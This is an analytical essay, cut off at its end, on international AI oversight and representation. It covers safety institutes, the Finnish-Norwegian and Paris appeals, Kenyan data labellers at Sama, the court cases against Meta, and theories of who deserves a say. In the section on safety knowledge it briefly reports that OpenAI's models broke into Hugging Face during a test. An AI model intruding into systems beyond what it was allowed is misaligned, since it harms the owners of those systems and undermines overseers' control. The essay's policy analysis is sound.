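The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It comes closer to actual inspection than any UN body. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts eleven members, two of them, Kenya and Singapore, from the Global South. But the average Singaporean is at least as rich as the average American, so Kenya is really the only one.

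In 2025 members of the network jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that the safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Both models were open-weight, so the testers didn't need the developers' consent. They would need it to test a closed model, and no treaty obliges Britain to share its findings with Kenya. Kenya's membership lets it help design tests, which is valuable, but doesn't give it the right to run them on the newest American models.

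Galdon Clavell and Magaard object instead that the institutes study dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, while none has the job of checking the systems that already score patients, welfare claimants and job seekers. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of such systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Britain alone has 524 firms that sell AI checking services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding.

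Their organisation, Eticas, sells audits and would gain from that rule, and most of the systems they examined were not frontier models. Still, a wrong score from an ordinary government algorithm may be more likely to harm a welfare claimant in Latin America than an engineered pandemic is, and a global body for frontier models might not cover such algorithms.

The table shows which of the five powers of oversight each body has over a developer. It leaves out what the body's members can do under their own laws.

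| Body | Information | Testing | Consultation | Complaint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Published research and what companies volunteer | None | None | None | None |
| Global Dialogue | What companies choose to tell it | None | All states may speak, but developers need not respond | None | None |
| AI summits | What companies promise to publish | None | Invited governments can seek promises | None | None |
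| Network of safety institutes | What members and developers agree to share | Open-weight models; closed ones with consent | None by right | None | None |
| Security Council | Can invite executives to speak | Could order states to require tests | Fifteen states | None | Could order sanctions, but five states have a veto |

### Three calls for something stronger

Two days before the council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal whose proposals would fill some of these gaps. The signatories ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members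 to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

The leaders demand mandatory testing from companies, but it isn't clear who would require the tests. A test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company that skips it, and the leaders propose no penalties. The new institution could require the tests and punish companies that skip them, but the leaders ask states only to explore it.

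Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Central and Southeast Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore |
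| North America and Australia | Australia, Canada |

More than half of the 20 signatory countries are European, and none is in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. Together they have about 6% of the world's population. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The appeal remains open to other leaders, so the list may become more representative, but the appeal began as a largely European plan for a global institution. Inviting other countries to sign a finished text would not be enough to meet Mottley's standard.

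France then launched its own appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France, Canada and Finland, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) adds that the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

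Companies that would have to do the testing have signed the Paris Call, but not the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Getting their signatures required weaker wording, and the company that most needs outside testing may be one that doesn't sign.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious request. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety that Mottley hosted in Bridgetown. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.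 With a shared reporting system, Barbados could learn of an incident like the Hugging Face hack at the same time as the EU.

Guterres will leave office before the deadline, since a new Secretary-General takes over on 1 January 2027. The summit's declaration called mainly for investment in the Global South's AI capacity, and participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. Barbados's experts would need these chips to test even a model they had downloaded, though the chips would not give the country power over a developer.

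### What an institution could do without American consent

Any such institution would have to oversee companies under US jurisdiction, and the US government rejects global governance of AI. It did send a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. At home it has preferred less strict arrangements, and in September President Trump had leading executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes.

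The United States can't veto a General Assembly vote, but it can withhold money. Its share of the UN's regular budget is 22%, the largest of any country, and by early 2026 it was billions of dollars behind on its payments. Chesterman writes that when the UN discussed AI institutions in 2024, there was little support for anything ambitious and even less funding. He expects major change to require a crisis, as it took Hiroshima to bring about the International Atomic Energy Agency. His broader objection is that designing an institution doesn't give powerful states and companies a reason to obey it.

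China, the other home state, speaks more favorably of the UN but has not accepted outside inspection of its developers either. At the September session, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology "cliques" and recommended open-source models. China is also building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed up to, few of them African and none Western. Schoemaker describes it as a body for cooperation rather than rule-making.

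The International Atomic Energy Agency is one of the most common models in proposals for AI institutions. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and its 35-member board can report violators to the UN Security Council. All member states vote at an annual conference, but the board makes many of the important decisions, and some of its seats go to the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. The United States also chooses which of its civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rules would give a country like Barbados a vote at the conference, but the United States would decide which of its laboratories inspectors could enter.

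Rules for cars suggest a better prospect. Countries negotiate technical standards for brakes, lights and other parts in a UN forum in Geneva, and the European Union requires any car sold in its market to meet many of them. The United States has not joined the main agreement, but American carmakers still have to meet those standards to sell in Europe. A UN body could similarly write tests for frontier models, and the EU could make passing them a condition of sale. Countries such as Barbados, whose markets are too small to enforce such a rule, would then have a part in writing it.

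Like the AI Act, this would cover only models that a company wants to sell in Europe, and European officials would have to give up some control over their own rules. The car agreement also suggests that many countries might not take part, since only a handful of African countries have joined it. Schoemaker raises the same problem with the UN's digital negotiations, where some governments can't afford to send anyone and some ministries lack the expertise to form a position.

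### Seats for governments, and what civil-society groups asked for

Even if every state had a well-prepared delegate, the seats would belong to governments. Barbados and India would each have one vote, though India has about 5,000 times as many people. The UN also seats governments whether or not their people elected them. A Congolese miner might have very different views on cobalt from the minister who speaks for Congo, but would have no separate way to bring a complaint.

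The Geneva Dialogue was more open than most UN meetings, and its organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building AI capacity first in these submissions, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. The other groups included companies and academics, so their ranking does not measure what ordinary people want, but the difference suggests that a chamber of governments would set different priorities from a more mixed one.

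Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, brought five demands to Geneva. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil-society groups, published them in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The coalitions wanted the Dialogue to:

- end "AI extractivism", meaning an industry that takes labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South and keeps the profits elsewhere;
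- apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", from climate agreements, under which all countries have duties but richer ones that did more to cause the problem carry more of them;
- tackle the impunity of companies along the chains that supply data and AI;
- design rules for data that share its benefits fairly across the world;
- invest in publicly owned computing power.

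In their statement, the coalitions say the "many summits and conversations" about AI have failed to deal with these issues. They object as much to the distribution of work and wealth as to the danger of a runaway model. A treaty requiring every frontier model to be tested for biological weapons risks would meet none of the five demands.

In a keynote at the Dialogue, Raman Jit Singh Chima of APC said he felt "a bit uneasy" about the rush to design new bodies for AI while older internet forums remained unfinished. Chima argued that digital cooperation had succeeded when governments worked alongside civil society, engineers, academics and companies (APC, 2026). This argument supports including more kinds of people, but it doesn't go as far as giving them any of the five powers.

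The chairs' four points of convergence include some of what the coalitions wanted, such as investment in computing power, but don't address corporate impunity. Guterres came closer to doing so on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that accountability "must also reach the companies that build these systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that he said had earned trust by being answerable for their products. National regulators can ground an aircraft, withdraw a drug or shut a reactor, but no UN body yet has comparable power over an AI model.

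## The case for seating data workers and other affected people directly

The Kenyan government can speak at the UN, but it might not represent the Kenyans who label training data for American companies. It wants more outsourcing contracts, while many people who work under those contracts want better pay and the freedom to sue. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a Nairobi audience that his government had changed the law so that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again. The bill was still before parliament, and would have made the local contractor responsible for workers' claims instead of its foreign client. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has in effect put it on Meta's side.

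Supporters of direct representation want data workers and other affected people to elect and remove their own delegates to the bodies that oversee developers. They argue mainly that these people know things that ministers and American campaigners don't. A worker in Nairobi knows how many minutes she had to read a passage before labelling it, and may have seen a model give a dangerous answer months before its release. An American group could ask her, but it would have to find her first, and it would decide for itself what to do with her answer. A delegate she had elected would have to justify that decision to her.

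### What data workers do for a frontier model

For a chatbot, data workers' tasks come roughly in this order:

1. Workers label passages as violent, sexual, hateful or harmless. The developer trains a small classifier on the labels and uses it to clean the training text, and later to catch bad answers.
2. Workers write questions with good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
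3. Workers compare several of the model's answers to the same question and rank them.
4. Workers try to make the model misbehave, for example by asking for help with a crime in a roundabout way, and record what succeeded.
5. Specialists such as doctors and programmers write hard problems and marking schemes, which the developer uses for more training and for tests.

The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. In the usual method, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the workers' choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the workers tend to prefer confident answers to cautious ones, the chatbot will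 probably become more confident.

A few dozen data workers can have a large effect on a model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained a model on their work. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Among the contractors who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. The contractors followed OpenAI's written instructions, so they had little say in the model they influenced.

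### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

A developer rarely hires these workers itself. It contracts with an outsourcing company or an online platform, which may subcontract some of the work, and the last company in the chain recruits the workers and sets their pay. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* argues that this arrangement lets technology companies shift responsibility to vendors in countries that enforce labour laws weakly.

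The best-documented example dates from late 2021, when OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen people in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described the work using contracts, payslips and interviews with four workers.

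OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74, and the $12.50 also had to cover its offices, benefits and supervisors.

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally and that they rarely had time for counselling. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that pay and mental-health care were Sama's responsibility.

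In February 2022 Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a batch of 1,400 for $787.50, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. By Sama's account, its East African team alerted executives "right away", and the company cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not opened the files. Managers told workers that Sama had instead cancelled the work because of bad publicity over its moderation work for Facebook.

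If Sama's account is right, people in East Africa noticed that something had gone badly wrong at an American developer. Supporters of direct representation have this kind of knowledge in mind. But nobody asked the labellers whether to end the text project too. Most of them moved to work without their $70 monthly bonus, nearly a third of a junior labeller's pay, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare staff such material, the staff answered that the work "was a way to provide for our families". An American child-safety group with a seat at OpenAI would have welcomed the cancellation and might never have heard about the bonus.

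### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, found average monthly earnings of about 21,850 shillings for women and 26,100 for men (roughly $170 and $200) from their main employer or platform. Several years earlier, when prices were lower, Sama paid junior labellers on the OpenAI project a basic salary of 21,000 shillings, before bonuses. Most survey respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover both living expenses and the costs of self-employment, such as internet access and insurance.

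The sample is small, and WageIndicator collected it from volunteers during mass layoffs, so it can't show how common low pay is. Still, some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, and women worked an average of 20 unpaid hours, presumably spending much of that time looking for the next task.

Job insecurity troubles many workers as much as pay does. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) quotes a former moderator whose employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, with no stable income and no date for her return. Conditions may be worse at subcontractors for Chinese AI companies, which recruit through WhatsApp. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports workloads of up to 26,000 videos per person per day, which would leave less than two seconds per video in a 12-hour shift.

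The evidence from Asia is older. By 2023 at least 10,000 people in the Philippines had worked through Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Many told The Washington Post that the platform had delayed, cut or withheld their pay, though Scale said such problems were rare. India's software industry association estimated that about 70,000 Indians worked in data labelling in 2021 and that American clients provided about 60% of the revenue.

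Developers need less of the simplest data work now that AI models can do much of the routine rating, but they still pay well for expertise. Mercor, an American company that recruits specialists to train models, said in late 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. Kenyan companies are trying to follow this shift in demand. CloudFactory began in Kenya with jobs such as transcription, and since 2024 has taken on a wide range of AI work, according to AFP's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025).

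Most of WageIndicator's respondents had a bachelor's degree, so many could take better-paid work if it came to Nairobi. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan, has done data work for eight years, including writing prompts for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. WageIndicator says ordinary employers give him no credit for this work.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Data workers have made more progress towards holding a foreign company to account in Kenya's courts than anywhere else. Their main target has been Meta, which hired Sama to moderate Facebook posts and later to label data for its AI. The table also includes a case brought by people endangered by Facebook posts, because it raises the same question about Kenyan courts.

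| Who sued | Main claims | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, in May 2022 | Human trafficking, poor pay and mental-health care, union-busting | In April 2026 the court refused Sama's request to dismiss the amended petition |
| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, in December 2022 | Facebook's algorithms spread incitement during the Tigray war | The High Court scheduled arguments on new evidence for 12 November 2026 |
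| About 185 moderators, in March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, and a new contractor's refusal to hire them | An April 2026 ruling cleared the way for a full hearing |
| Thirty former Sama workers, in a suit reported in August 2026 | Abusive conditions in AI training, and unlawful secrecy agreements | No ruling yet reported |

Meta has argued in the three older cases that Kenyan courts have no power over a company that isn't registered in Kenya. In the labour cases, it has also argued that it never employed the moderators. Judges have let all three cases proceed. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, explains that in February 2023 the labour court kept Meta in Motaung's case partly because the company offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue from them.

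In June 2023 another judge of that court, Byram Ongaya, made an interim ruling that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", in part because they worked in Meta's software. Foxglove, a British non-profit that backs the moderators, wrote in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that it believed the ruling was the first of its kind in the world. In September 2024 Meta lost its appeal over whether the moderators could sue it in Kenya, AP reported.

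One petitioner in the Ethiopian case is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed outside his home in 2021 after people attacked him in Facebook posts. The High Court gave a different reason for hearing this case. Gathimba explains that the court claimed jurisdiction because moderators were reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. Sama stopped that work three months later, but the case continued.

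These rulings have brought the workers little so far. Ongaya ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care, but the court later refused the moderators' request to hold the company in contempt. Mediation failed in 2023, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of using it to delay the cases. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its decisions in both labour cases, and petitioners called this a setback, according to Capital FM (2026). After the April ruling Mutemi said the moderators would finally get "their day in court", according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), but nearly four years after Motaung sued there was still no hearing date.

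The moderators depend on outsiders for money and legal advice, as they would if someone else acted for them. But because they are the plaintiffs, nobody can settle their claims without their consent. When Public Citizen sues OpenAI on the public's behalf, nobody in Nairobi can reject a settlement.

### Why moderators' cases matter to people who train AI

Moderating posts and labelling training data are similar jobs, and the same contractor often does both. For OpenAI, Sama's workers read disturbing material and sorted it into categories, the same method Facebook had used to detect hate speech. The contracts are similar too, so a court that rejects Meta's defence in a moderation case will have less reason to accept the same defence in a case about AI training.

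The reasoning in the Motaung case could apply to OpenAI, which also sells its products to Kenyans. Ongaya's reasoning fits better when workers use the developer's own software than when they use a contractor's platform, so a developer could weaken the argument by changing which software they use. A Kenyan ruling also doesn't bind judges in the Philippines or India. Still, workers who won damages could collect them through an American court more easily than a Kenyan regulator could collect a fine.

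The newest suit is about AI training itself. The workers allege that they had to label sexual and violent material, some of it involving children, and later footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). They say that Sama made them sign agreements that bound them to silence even after they left, and they want the court to void those agreements. Such agreements matter beyond this dispute because workers who may not describe their job to anyone can't warn a regulator about it.

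### Associations, unions and an international treaty

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Nairobi. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* calls it Africa's first union for content moderators. In April 2025, also in Nairobi, unions from nine countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines, launched a global alliance of moderators. Its demands include limits on exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, a living wage and counselling that continues for two years after a worker leaves.

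People who label data have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. It gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had about 1,100 by June 2026. Its president, Joan Kinyua, a former labeller, has helped write a model contract and a voluntary code of conduct, according to the programme for a 2025 talk, *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up*. One contractor, CloudFactory, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. The association counts this as progress, which suggests that workers had even less security before.

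A Kenyan court ruled in June 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The same month, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty with binding standards for platform work. The treaty covers pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty covers.

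The convention binds only the states that ratify it. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains that it applies to people who find work through digital platforms, whether or not they are employees. Someone who labels images through an app is therefore covered, but it is less clear whether the convention helps people like Sama's staff, who worked in an office for an ordinary outsourcing company.

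The ILO's process for making treaties may support the case for direct representation better than this treaty does. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each votes independently. Kenya's worker delegate was therefore free to vote differently from its government on the convention, which passed by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. An AI body could copy this arrangement. But governments choose the worker delegates in agreement with the largest labour organisations, so a new association with 1,100 members would have little chance of filling Kenya's worker seat.

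National laws on worker representation can exclude workers employed abroad. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but only those employed in Germany may vote. A shareholder in the travel company TUI, which had about 10,000 workers in Germany and 40,000 elsewhere, challenged this rule, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2017. If American law gave AI workers a board seat on the same terms, only those employed in the United States could vote, which would exclude data labellers in Nairobi.

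### What the safety rules say about these workers

The safety plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025 deal with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. None sets a standard for the pay, quotas or mental-health care of the people who label data. Developers make such promises elsewhere, if at all. In 2022, for example, DeepMind described guidelines for paying and treating data workers, which it had drawn up with the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit.

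California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to disclose who labelled their data or on what terms. The three states' definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude the injuries that moderators describe. If a thousand labellers developed post-traumatic stress over several years, there would be no single incident to report. California's whistleblower protection leaves out contractors, so it wouldn't help Sama's workers.

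### Is this a matter of safety at all?

Legislators could reply that they left these workers out on purpose. Labour law covers wages and trauma, and a body set up to prevent an engineered pandemic needs biologists who can test a model. If a delegate from Nairobi spent every meeting on pay, the body would have less time to discuss pathogens.

The workers can answer part of this well, because bad working conditions can produce bad safety data. Three of the labellers on the OpenAI project said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At 250, they would have had just over two minutes for each, and some passages were well over 1,000 words long, which takes most people about four minutes to read. Sama put the number at 70, which would have left nearly eight minutes for each. The labellers could tell which account was true, which a safety tester couldn't learn from the finished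 filter.

People who rate answers also see problems in a model before the public does. In December 2024, contractors working on Google's Gemini told TechCrunch that they could no longer skip questions outside their expertise, including some about medicine, and had to rate the parts they understood. Google said the ratings didn't directly affect its algorithms, but a health regulator might still have wanted to know who was checking the answers.

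The smart glasses are an even clearer example. In February 2026, workers in Nairobi told Swedish newspapers that they were labelling footage from the glasses of people using the toilet and having sex. If the workers had not spoken up, the people in the footage might never have found out. HapaKenya's *Meta Ends Sama Contract* (2026) reports that Kenya's data protection office had opened an investigation by the end of March.

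Labellers see much less of the dangers that most worry frontier developers. For example, no contractor in Kenya was watching when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Companies also divide the work into small tasks and often hide the client's name, so a labeller may not know which model produced an alarming answer.

A regulator could also learn much of what labellers know without giving them seats, by protecting contractors' staff who report problems, wherever they live, and overriding their secrecy agreements. This reform would be simpler, and the argument that labellers have useful knowledge supports it at least as strongly as it supports seats. But officials would still decide which reports to act on. They might investigate a faulty medical filter and ignore the quota that caused it, and workers without a vote could do nothing about it.

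### Contracts that can move to another country

Workers who organise also risk losing their jobs. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the smart-glasses story, and on 16 April 2026 Sama gave 1,108 people in Nairobi six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) suggests that this may have happened because workers spoke out. Other labellers will have noticed the timing, although it doesn't prove that Meta was retaliating.

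Data workers in Kenya had lost work before. After Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023, the work went to another contractor, Majorel. The dismissed moderators accuse Majorel of refusing to hire them on Meta's instructions. By 2025 Majorel had about 150 people moderating for Meta in Ghana. Remotasks stopped offering work in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, with little warning.

A worker with few savings might reasonably prefer a bad contract to none. In *How fragile Kenya's AI economy really is*, Otieno (2026) proposes that Kenya's government buy data labelling for its own AI projects from Nairobi firms, so that the industry depends less on foreign clients. That might save some jobs, but it would not give anyone a say over a developer in California.

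The workers' organisations would rather give developers less reason to move the work. If unions in Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines ask for the same minimum terms, a developer gains less by leaving any one country. Lawyers can also follow the work to a new country, and by April 2025 they were preparing cases over Majorel's moderators in Ghana. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab wants Kenya to regulate outsourcing more tightly. If Kenya did so alone, it could drive away the next contract. A duty on the developer, wherever its contractors are, would avoid this problem, but only a government with power over the developer could enforce it.

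Some of the work is also hard to move to another country. A company can shift English labelling from Nairobi to Manila within weeks, but it needs Swahili speakers to judge answers in Swahili. Specialists have even more bargaining power, though a developer can find English-speaking doctors in many countries.

### The other people affected

Data workers are a small share of the people AI affects. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work. Even if all of them labelled data for AI, they would be at most about 5% of the world's population. Their interests can also conflict with other people's. A court order stopping the development of new models might protect a hospital in Dhaka from a cyberattack but put labellers in Nairobi out of work.

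Supporters can answer that they are asking for only some of the seats. Data workers are also easier to organise than most affected people, because contractors have lists of them and the workers already have associations that could run an election. The Data Labelers Association couldn't yet speak for all data workers. It says it met and trained about 30,000 workers in six months, more than 25 times its membership. An election would therefore have to include people who hadn't joined.

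Professor Meareg's family belonged to no such group before the posts about him appeared, and nobody can draw up a voter list of the people the next viral post will endanger. A body that wanted to include such people could choose some members by lottery, as the organisers of a global assembly on climate change did in 2021. Everyone would then have some chance of a seat, but voters could not remove the members chosen this way.

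## Whether being affected gives a right to a say

A lottery for seats on an oversight body needs a rule about who is eligible. The best-known candidate is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give people a say in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

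Fung and Gray take their example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no lawful way to object, so one of them sends soldiers. A company in San Francisco that trains a dangerous model is in much the same position as the billionaire, except that hundreds of millions of people also choose to use its product.

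Three imaginary people can serve as a test. A woman in Nairobi labels training data for an American developer through a contractor. A shopkeeper in Pune uses the developer's chatbot every day. A farmer in the Bolivian highlands has never used AI, but a pathogen designed with the help of the developer's model could kill him.

### Why the principle keeps expanding

Robert Goodin's "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) is the usual starting point because it takes the word "affected" literally and works out what follows. Suppose a council must decide whether a developer may release a new model, and its members should be the people its decision affects. The council can't decide until it has members, but who should be a member depends on what it decides.

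Goodin concluded that nearly everybody should have a vote on nearly everything, and admitted that this was wildly impractical. Limiting the vote to people a decision will *probably* affect doesn't help much, because the probabilities depend on who is deciding. A council of Californian engineers would probably decide differently from a council of Bolivian farmers. The alternative is to include everyone the decision could *possibly* affect, which means everyone on Earth, because a council can choose its own agenda. If somebody proposed giving every Bolivian a share of the developer's profits, for example, a Bolivian farmer would gain if the proposal passed and miss out if it failed, so he has an interest in it either way. A similar proposal could be made for anyone else.

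On Goodin's expansive reading, the labeller, the shopkeeper and the farmer all get a vote, but only because everyone does. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its purpose. Grant and Keohane similarly argue that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could take part in OPEC's deliberations.

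One could try to stop the electorate from expanding by counting only serious interests. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) lists this among the choices that anyone must make to state the principle fully. Such a limit would exclude people whom a new model merely annoys, but it wouldn't shrink the electorate for a decision that might cause a pandemic.

Goodin's more modest later proposal, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), argues that voting by territory made sense when people interacted most often and most deeply with their neighbours, and that this is much less true now. Local voters would still decide local matters. A new, limited tier of government would handle only what crosses borders, and everyone affected by those matters would elect it. The Bolivian farmer could then help choose the people who set safety tests for frontier models, but he could not vote on California's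 school budget. This electorate is much more sensible than the one in the 2007 article, but the United States would still have to agree to hand over authority to the new tier.

### A say for people under coercion

*Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) starts from coercion instead of effects. The article is about immigration, and its argument is roughly as follows. To be autonomous, a person needs independence from other people's will as well as decent options. Coercion always takes away that independence, which is why a slave with a generous master is still not free. A state that coerces people, by force or by threat, therefore owes them a justification. Border guards coerce foreigners, so the state owes foreigners a justification too.

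For Abizadeh, democratic justification also requires that the people under the rules actually take part in making them. Many liberals would be satisfied if everyone *could* accept the rules, but an enlightened autocrat could write fair laws without asking anybody.

Some philosophy of AI falls on the liberal side of this distinction. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel considers several methods of choosing a system's principles, including choosing them from behind a veil of ignorance, as people would if they didn't know their own place in society. A developer in San Francisco could do that conscientiously without consulting anyone in Bolivia, so by Abizadeh's standard the result might be just but wouldn't be democratic.

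This view is hard to apply to frontier developers because they don't coerce many people. A pathogen would kill the farmer without a guard having stopped him at a border or anyone having given him an order. Under this view he gets no say over the company, even though his life is at stake. The data worker may be under coercion if a court would enforce her secrecy agreement, but that court would be Kenyan, and she already votes in Kenya.

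The shopkeeper's case is closer to coercion. Abizadeh defines a coercive act as one that removes an option a person would otherwise have had, and the US government did that to the shopkeeper when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreigners. The philosopher David Miller replied to Abizadeh in 2010 that closing one option while others remain open is prevention, not coercion. On that view, nobody coerced the shopkeeper, because he could have switched to a Chinese model. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* would exclude him for another reason. It holds that only people subject to coercion involuntarily and indefinitely are owed democratic legitimation, and the June order lasted 18 days.

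A related view, which seems narrower than the all-affected principle, would give a vote to everyone whom a law binds. But *Proximity Principle, Adieu* points out that states also claim the right to punish foreigners abroad, for instance for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. The view has rather strange results for AI, since Illinois's safety law can bind a developer in Hangzhou, whose staff might then have a claim to vote in Illinois while the farmer would have none. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find enough difficulties of this kind to suggest treating being bound by a law as one way of being affected by it.

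### A say in proportion to one's stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects their lives, rather than equal votes. Everyone with a stake, and no one else, would get some power. Strong feelings don't count as a stake, so an American campaigner wouldn't get extra votes on conditions in Nairobi by caring about them. Votes would be equal when everyone has about the same amount to gain or lose.

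Suppose the labeller, the shopkeeper and a second user vote on moving the labelling work to a cheaper contractor in another country. Suppose also that, on a score of how well each person's life goes, the move would lower the labeller from 25 to 16 and raise each user from 81 to 84. With equal votes, the move passes by two to one. If each vote is weighted by the number of points that voter would gain or lose, the labeller has 9 against the users' combined 6, and the move fails.

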